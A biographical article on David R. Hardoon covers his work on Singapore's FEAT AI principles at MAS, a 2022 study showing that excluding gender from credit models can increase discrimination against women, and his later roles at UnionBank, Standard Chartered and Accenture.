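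The FEAT principles remain in place alongside MAS's guidelines on AI risk management. *MAS publishes consultation paper on proposed guidelines on AI risk management*, by the law firm Baker McKenzie, says the draft guidelines were meant to complement the principles. *Understanding the MAS Consultation Paper on AI risk Management for Financial Institutions* (2025), by another law firm, Stephenson Harwood, describes them as building on FEAT with more rigorous expectations. In March 2026 a consortium of 24 firms completed an AI risk toolkit as a practical companion to the guidelines, as Veritas was for FEAT (Mondo Visione, *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Partners Industry To Develop AI Risk Management Toolkit*, 2026).

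MAS guidelines do not have the force of law, but MAS can consider how well a firm follows them when it assesses the firm's risk. This gives firms a stronger reason to comply than FEAT did. Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, reported that MAS also kept the flexible approach of 2018 and said that respondents to the consultation strongly supported it. Many of the respondents were probably firms that prefer flexible rules, so their support is weak evidence that such rules protect customers well.

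### How much credit Hardoon deserves

A biography from London Speaker Bureau Asia, a speakers' agency, says Hardoon "pioneered" both FEAT and the Veritas consortium. For FEAT the claim has some basis, but "co-led the development of" would be more accurate. He co-chaired the committee with Hsieh, was its only serving MAS official and spoke for MAS when the principles came out. The text also drew on eight other members and a consultation, and it is unclear who wrote which parts.

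The claim about Veritas is harder to assess. As MAS's adviser on AI, Hardoon may have helped start the consortium, but its members developed the methods. By the time the 2022 papers came out, the MAS official speaking for the project was Sopnendu Mohanty, the chief fintech officer.

### Special Advisor (Artificial Intelligence)

After MAS published the FEAT principles in November 2018, Hardoon moved from Chief Data Officer to a new post, Special Advisor (Artificial Intelligence). The exact date is uncertain, but he had the new title by the time of a 2019 interview, The Asian Banker's *Doing AI for the sake of AI doesn't make much sense*. Vincent Loy, who headed MAS's Technology Group, took over as Chief Data Officer in the interim.

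According to finews.asia's *MAS Chief Data Officer Moves To Newly Created Role*, he now reported to Jacqueline Loh, the deputy managing director for markets and development, and worked closely with Mohanty and the FinTech & Innovation Group. This moved him from the supervisory side of MAS to the side that helps the industry grow. He said there was a "healthy tension" between the two. He was to pass on what he learned from the industry to the supervisors and policymakers, who would develop the rules.

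His duties were to develop an AI strategy for the financial sector and to promote the flow of data across borders. Although his job was to encourage the use of AI, he told The Asian Banker that using it for its own sake made little sense. He also counted it as a success if a firm understood AI well enough to decide against it. Many AI methods dated back to the 1960s and 1970s, he said, and firms could buy them, build them or find a partner. The hard part was fitting them into a business, which might mean changing how people worked. He therefore wanted AI to be kept close to the business units, at least for now, and not in a technical support department.

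He applied this view to MAS's AI grants. Firms had to pay part of the cost, and Hardoon argued that they would not waste their own money. This is optimistic, since companies often spend their own money on fashionable technology they end up not using. Applicants also had to explain from the start how they would put the project into operation if it worked, which was probably a more useful condition. They had to describe how the project would affect their staff and what training they would need as well.

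Hardoon opposed laws that require companies to keep data in the country where they collect it. He argued that these laws raise costs and can make financial crime harder to detect, because a bank needs to see flows of money across borders as one network. He distinguished letting data flow from sharing it, and compared data stored abroad to an embassy, which stays under its home country's authority. The comparison describes an aim more than an existing arrangement, since embassies have treaty protection that a bank's data in a foreign data centre generally lacks. He also mentioned the alternative of sending the algorithm to the data, so that a compliance officer in one country can learn about a risk in another without moving the records.

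Hardoon was also an external adviser to Singapore's anti-corruption agency, the Corrupt Practices Investigation Bureau, during this period. It is unclear exactly when he left MAS.

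## Philippine banking, Standard Chartered and Accenture

Hardoon had left MAS by May 2020, when Union Bank of the Philippines (UnionBank) announced that it had appointed him Senior Advisor for Data and Artificial Intelligence. According to Inquirer Business' *UnionBank appoints world-leading Data Scientist to further advance digital capabilities* (2020), he reported to the bank's chief executive, Edwin Bautista. He was to work on data infrastructure, data governance and machine learning for the bank and its parent company, Aboitiz Equity Ventures. The article also lists earlier jobs at SAS from 2010 to 2013 and at Azendian from 2013 to 2017.

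### UnionBank and Aboitiz Data Innovation

He later became an executive, and a September 2022 interview in Manila Bulletin, *UnionBank on keeping banking relevant with data science and artificial intelligence*, gives his title as Chief Data and AI Officer. According to his panellist page at MIT Sloan Management Review, *David R. Hardoon*, he at some point held three other posts alongside that one. He was chief executive of Aboitiz Data Innovation (ADI), the Aboitiz group's data and AI company; chief data and innovation officer of the group; and chief data officer of UnionDigital Bank, UnionBank's digital-only subsidiary.

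He then returned to UnionBank as a senior advisor while still running Aboitiz Data Innovation (ADI), according to ADI's *Chief Executive Officer* page. The page is undated, but the change probably came before he joined Standard Chartered in April 2025.

People Matters' *Accenture appoints Dr. David R. Hardoon as Managing Director* credits him with founding ADI, making it a "multimillion-dollar business" with clients outside the group, and expanding UnionBank's data and AI team from 20 people to more than 150. The article, written about a later appointment, gives no accounts to support these claims.

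He was still advising the Corrupt Practices Investigation Bureau on AI when he joined UnionBank. He also advised the Central Provident Fund Board, which runs Singapore's compulsory savings scheme, on data science. A 2023 biography for the Singapore FinTech Festival describes both roles in the past tense. It is unclear what he worked on for either body.

### The 2022 lending study

ADI's best-documented project is a study of gender bias in lending, which it carried out with UnionBank and two business schools. IRCAI's *How Data Science and AI can reduce gender bias* (2022), an entry in a UNESCO-backed list of AI projects, rates the study "Excellent" and links to the code.

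The idea came from the lead author, Stephanie Kelley. People in the industry had told her that they were following the law but still saw results that discriminated by gender, according to Ivey Business School's *An Interview with Stephanie Kelley*. In a well-known complaint of this kind, about the Apple Card in 2019, a husband received a credit limit 20 times his wife's. New York's financial regulator found no violation of fair lending law.

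Hardoon and his UnionBank colleague Adrienne Heinrich are co-authors of the published study. In *Why Talking about ethics is not enough*, de Oliveira and Ruiz (2021) attribute an earlier working paper to Kelley and Anton Ovchinnikov, so Hardoon probably joined after the first version.

Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, asked how one lender's decisions would change under different laws. They used public data from Home Credit, an international consumer lender, on more than 300,000 borrowers, and simulated three legal regimes:

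- The lender may collect gender and use it in the model, as in Singapore, where the FEAT principles ask firms to justify doing so.
- The lender may collect gender but may not use it in the model that decides on individual loans, as in the European Union.
- The lender may neither collect nor use gender, as in the United States.

For each regime they trained machine learning models and traditional statistical ones, such as logistic regression, then compared discrimination, predictive quality and profit.

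They measured discrimination using positive predictive value, which here is the share of approved applicants who repay. A higher share among women suggests that the lender held them to a stricter standard.

### How leaving out gender can hurt women

*How Anti-Discriminatory Measures Can Worsen AI Bias*, an INSEAD Knowledge article by Ovchinnikov, explains the main result with an example about work experience. Women repay more reliably than men with the same experience, and people with more experience repay more reliably than those with less, so a woman with three years' experience may be as good a risk as a man with five.

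Some invented default rates show what happens next. Suppose the lender approves anyone whose estimated risk of default is 10% or less, and men make up 80% of past borrowers at each level of experience. (Ovchinnikov gives 80% as the average share of men among past borrowers worldwide.)

| Applicant | True risk of default | Model uses gender | Model without gender | Model without gender, trained on equal numbers of men and women |
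|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 3 years | 7% | Approved | Rejected | Approved |
| Man, 3 years | 12% | Rejected | Rejected | Approved |
| Woman, 5 years | 4% | Approved | Approved | Approved |
| Man, 5 years | 7% | Approved | Approved | Approved |

A model that doesn't use gender must give everyone with three years' experience the same estimate. Because most of the borrowers it learned from were men, that estimate is 0.8 × 12% + 0.2 × 7% = 11%, just over the limit. The woman with three years' experience is therefore refused a loan, although she is as good a risk as the man with five years' experience who gets one.

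The study's measure reflects this. Suppose half of the women who apply have three years' experience and half have five. When the model uses gender, 94.5% of approved women repay, compared with 93% of approved men. Without gender, only the women with five years' experience get loans, and 96% of them repay, so the gap between women's and men's repayment rates doubles from 1.5 percentage points to 3.

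In the Home Credit simulations, excluding gender increased discrimination by nearly 2.8 times. It also reduced profit by about 0.25%, because the lender made fewer loans. Smith School of Business' *AI Bias* reports that in one simulation, using gender would have cut women's rejection rates by 30 to 50% and left men's unchanged.

The cause was partly different from the one in the example. In a logistic regression, leaving out gender distorts the weights on related variables, a problem called omitted variable bias. In the machine learning models, leaving it out changed the training procedure itself. Modellers often create new features by combining existing ones, such as gender and income, and keep whichever predict best. Without gender, they cannot make combinations that include it, so they end up with a different model. Even so, the machine learning models discriminated less, predicted better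 and earned more than the statistical ones.

### The remedies

The simplest remedy, where the law allows it, is to use gender in the model. The study tested three other remedies for lenders that may collect gender but not use it in decisions. The lender can remove some men from the training data (down-sampling) or increase the number of women in it (up-sampling). It can also use gender only to choose the model's hyperparameters, which are settings such as how many variables to include, and then fit the model without gender.

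The fourth remedy is for lenders that are not allowed to collect gender data. A lender that also operates somewhere with looser rules can train a second model there to predict gender from other variables, then use the predictions in place of the missing data.

De Oliveira and Ruiz reproduce the results for each remedy from the working paper:

| Remedy | Change in discrimination | Change in average profit |
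|---|---|---|
| Down-sampling | −9.43% | −0.06% |
| Up-sampling | −2.55% | +0.04% |
| Choosing hyperparameters with gender | −24.56% | −0.11% |
| Using predicted gender | −62.08% | +0.01% |

Ovchinnikov later reported better figures for predicted gender. The second model was up to 91% accurate, and using its predictions cut discrimination by almost 70% and raised profit by 0.15%. If this reduction and the 2.8-fold increase start from the same baseline, using predicted gender returns discrimination to roughly its level with the real data.

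An accuracy of 91% may be less impressive than it sounds. Where 80% of applicants are men, a program that always guessed "man" would be right 80% of the time. It would also be wrong about every woman, and mistaking a woman for a man is the error that makes her lose the loan.

The published study describes its remedies as legally permissible, but de Oliveira and Ruiz write that US law prohibits the use of predicted gender. If they are right, the most effective remedy is unavailable in the US, the study's main example of a country that needs it.

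### How far the findings go

All of these results come from one data set and simulated decisions. The 2.8-fold increase is also hard to interpret without knowing the size of the original gap. A gap that grows from 1 to 2.8 percentage points matters less than one that grows from 5 to 14.

The choice of measure also matters. In the example, training on equal numbers of men and women gets loans for women with three years' experience, but also for riskier men. If half of the men have three years' experience, the share of approved men who repay falls to 90.5%, and the gap between men and women widens from 3 points to 4. By the study's measure, discrimination rises even though more women get loans. Rebalancing did reduce discrimination in the Home Credit data, but someone who cared mainly about approvals might rank the remedies differently.

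Collecting the data also raises a privacy objection. In *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) warn that firms may miscategorize people or use sensitive data in ways those people did not expect, and that there is a risk of expanding surveillance in the name of fairness. They do not oppose all collection, and consider privacy-protecting methods and giving the people concerned a say in how firms use the data. The objection seems strongest against predicted gender, where the lender infers something the law stopped it from asking.

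Kelley and colleagues reply that greater access to data should come with greater accountability. They argue that firms should at least be able to collect protected attributes to measure discrimination, since a lender that does not know who is a woman cannot easily check how it treats women. This is a persuasive case for measurement but a weaker answer on privacy, because holding a firm accountable after it misuses data does not undo the harm.

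Kelley told Ivey Business School that MAS had already put findings from this work into its AI ethics guidelines. She is unlikely to have meant the FEAT rule on personal attributes, because MAS published it two years before the first presentation of the study that IRCAI lists.

### Evidence from a US lender

Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) later tested a similar idea in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, an audit of 79,251 personal loans that a US fintech platform made in 2019 without using gender or race. They compared the profit on loans to different groups. A lender that judges risk accurately and prices loans to match should earn about the same return on every group, so a higher return on one group suggests that the lender overcharged that group.

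The platform earned 9.1% a year on loans to women and 8.3% on loans to men. The lender withheld its risk scores, so the researchers built a model from the same variables. The model was accurate for men but slightly overestimated women's risk. Adding gender and race removed the error and would have raised women's approval rate by 1.5 percentage points.

This supports the main finding of Kelley and colleagues, although the effect on approvals looks modest. The evidence is also limited because the platform could not legally ask for gender and had to estimate it from first names, and because the profit test covers only people who got loans.

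The results for race were the opposite. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7%, less than loans to any other group, and the model underestimated these borrowers' risk. Adding race and gender to the model would have lowered their approval rate by 3 points and raised their average interest rate by 0.8 points.

Using protected attributes therefore makes the estimates more accurate for each group, which helps groups whose risk the model would otherwise overstate and hurts those whose risk it would understate. Kelley limited her claim when she told Ivey Business School that women would benefit "in this setting", where they are a minority of borrowers and more creditworthy. The published study calls for rethinking the rules on protected attributes in general, which goes further than its evidence on gender can support.

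### Public views on governing AI

After leaving MAS, Hardoon also wrote for Central Banking as a contributing editor. He argued that regtech, technology that helps firms comply with regulation, deserved more investment, and that cryptocurrencies and central bank digital currencies should not get all the attention. For supervisors adopting AI, he recommended basic training, hubs of data scientists and suptech (supervisory technology). With Ovchinnikov and Theodoros Evgeniou, he called for new national and international rules on sharing data after Covid-19.

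In his answers on the MIT Sloan Management Review panel, which run to 2024, Hardoon agreed that responsible AI constrains innovation and thought it should, much as traffic rules limit how fast people drive. He wanted one central function to manage AI governance and each business unit to put it into practice. This fits his 2019 advice to keep AI close to the business.

Hardoon did not think companies were doing enough to manage AI risks, partly because few had put much AI into operation. He also doubted that anyone could call their spending on responsible AI adequate without common standards, agreement on what was enough and a way to verify other companies' claims. He made a tentative exception for regulated industries, but FEAT fell short on the same points.

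He was more relaxed about generative AI. He wrote that most responsible AI programmes already had the foundations they needed, including human oversight and explainability, and that any problem would lie in how firms applied them.

### Standard Chartered

On 7 April 2025 Standard Chartered (2025) announced Hardoon's appointment as its Global Head of AI Enablement, effective immediately. He was based in Singapore and reported to Mohammed Rahim, the group chief data officer. His job was to build the bank's AI capabilities and governance, promote data analytics and find where AI could add value.

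Later that year, he set out his approach in The Asian Banker's *Standard Chartered's risk-first approach to scaling AI globally*. He preferred the term "AI safety" to "responsible AI", arguing that all AI should be responsible. At the bank, AI safety covered data governance, cybersecurity, legal oversight, model risk and compliance. Researchers who study how to keep advanced AI under human control use the term differently. The bank's framework built on FEAT and aimed to apply the same method worldwide, despite differing national rules.

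Hardoon wanted each use of AI to bring in revenue, improve efficiency or reduce risk. To scale up AI, he favoured shared platforms with components that other business units could reuse. The bank would build some tools itself and develop others with partners, and it kept separate test environments for experiments.

The main example was SC GPT, a generative AI tool used by about 80,000 employees in 54 markets. Some compliance staff had used it to write macros that cut an eight-hour review to one hour. The article does not report whether the faster reviews missed more problems. The bank had introduced SC GPT in March, the month before Hardoon arrived, so he could have had little to do with its launch.

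On 18 March 2026, Bloomberg reported that Hardoon was leaving Standard Chartered. *StanChart's AI chief exiting less than a year after joining* (Suvarna, 2026) cited unnamed people who said he was on gardening leave, meaning he was still employed but not working. The bank declined to comment.

### Accenture

In June 2026 Hardoon joined the consulting firm Accenture as managing director and head of advanced AI for Southeast Asia, again based in Singapore. People Matters reports that he oversees strategy and deployment for generative AI, AI agents and responsible AI across industries. The Next Web's *StanChart's former AI chief joins Accenture as Southeast Asia head* (2026) reports that neither he nor the companies had specified his mandate beyond the region. In his announcement he wrote of "making AI real" for clients, with measurable effects on their businesses.

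People Matters lists several outside roles for him: honorary senior research associate at UCL, adviser to Singapore Management University and the organisation Connected Women, and independent non-executive director of Auto & General Services Southeast Asia.

He does not seem to have published a detailed view on the risks of AI agents since taking the job. His earlier position, that existing programmes mostly have the right foundations for generative AI, may not apply to systems that take actions as well as produce text.
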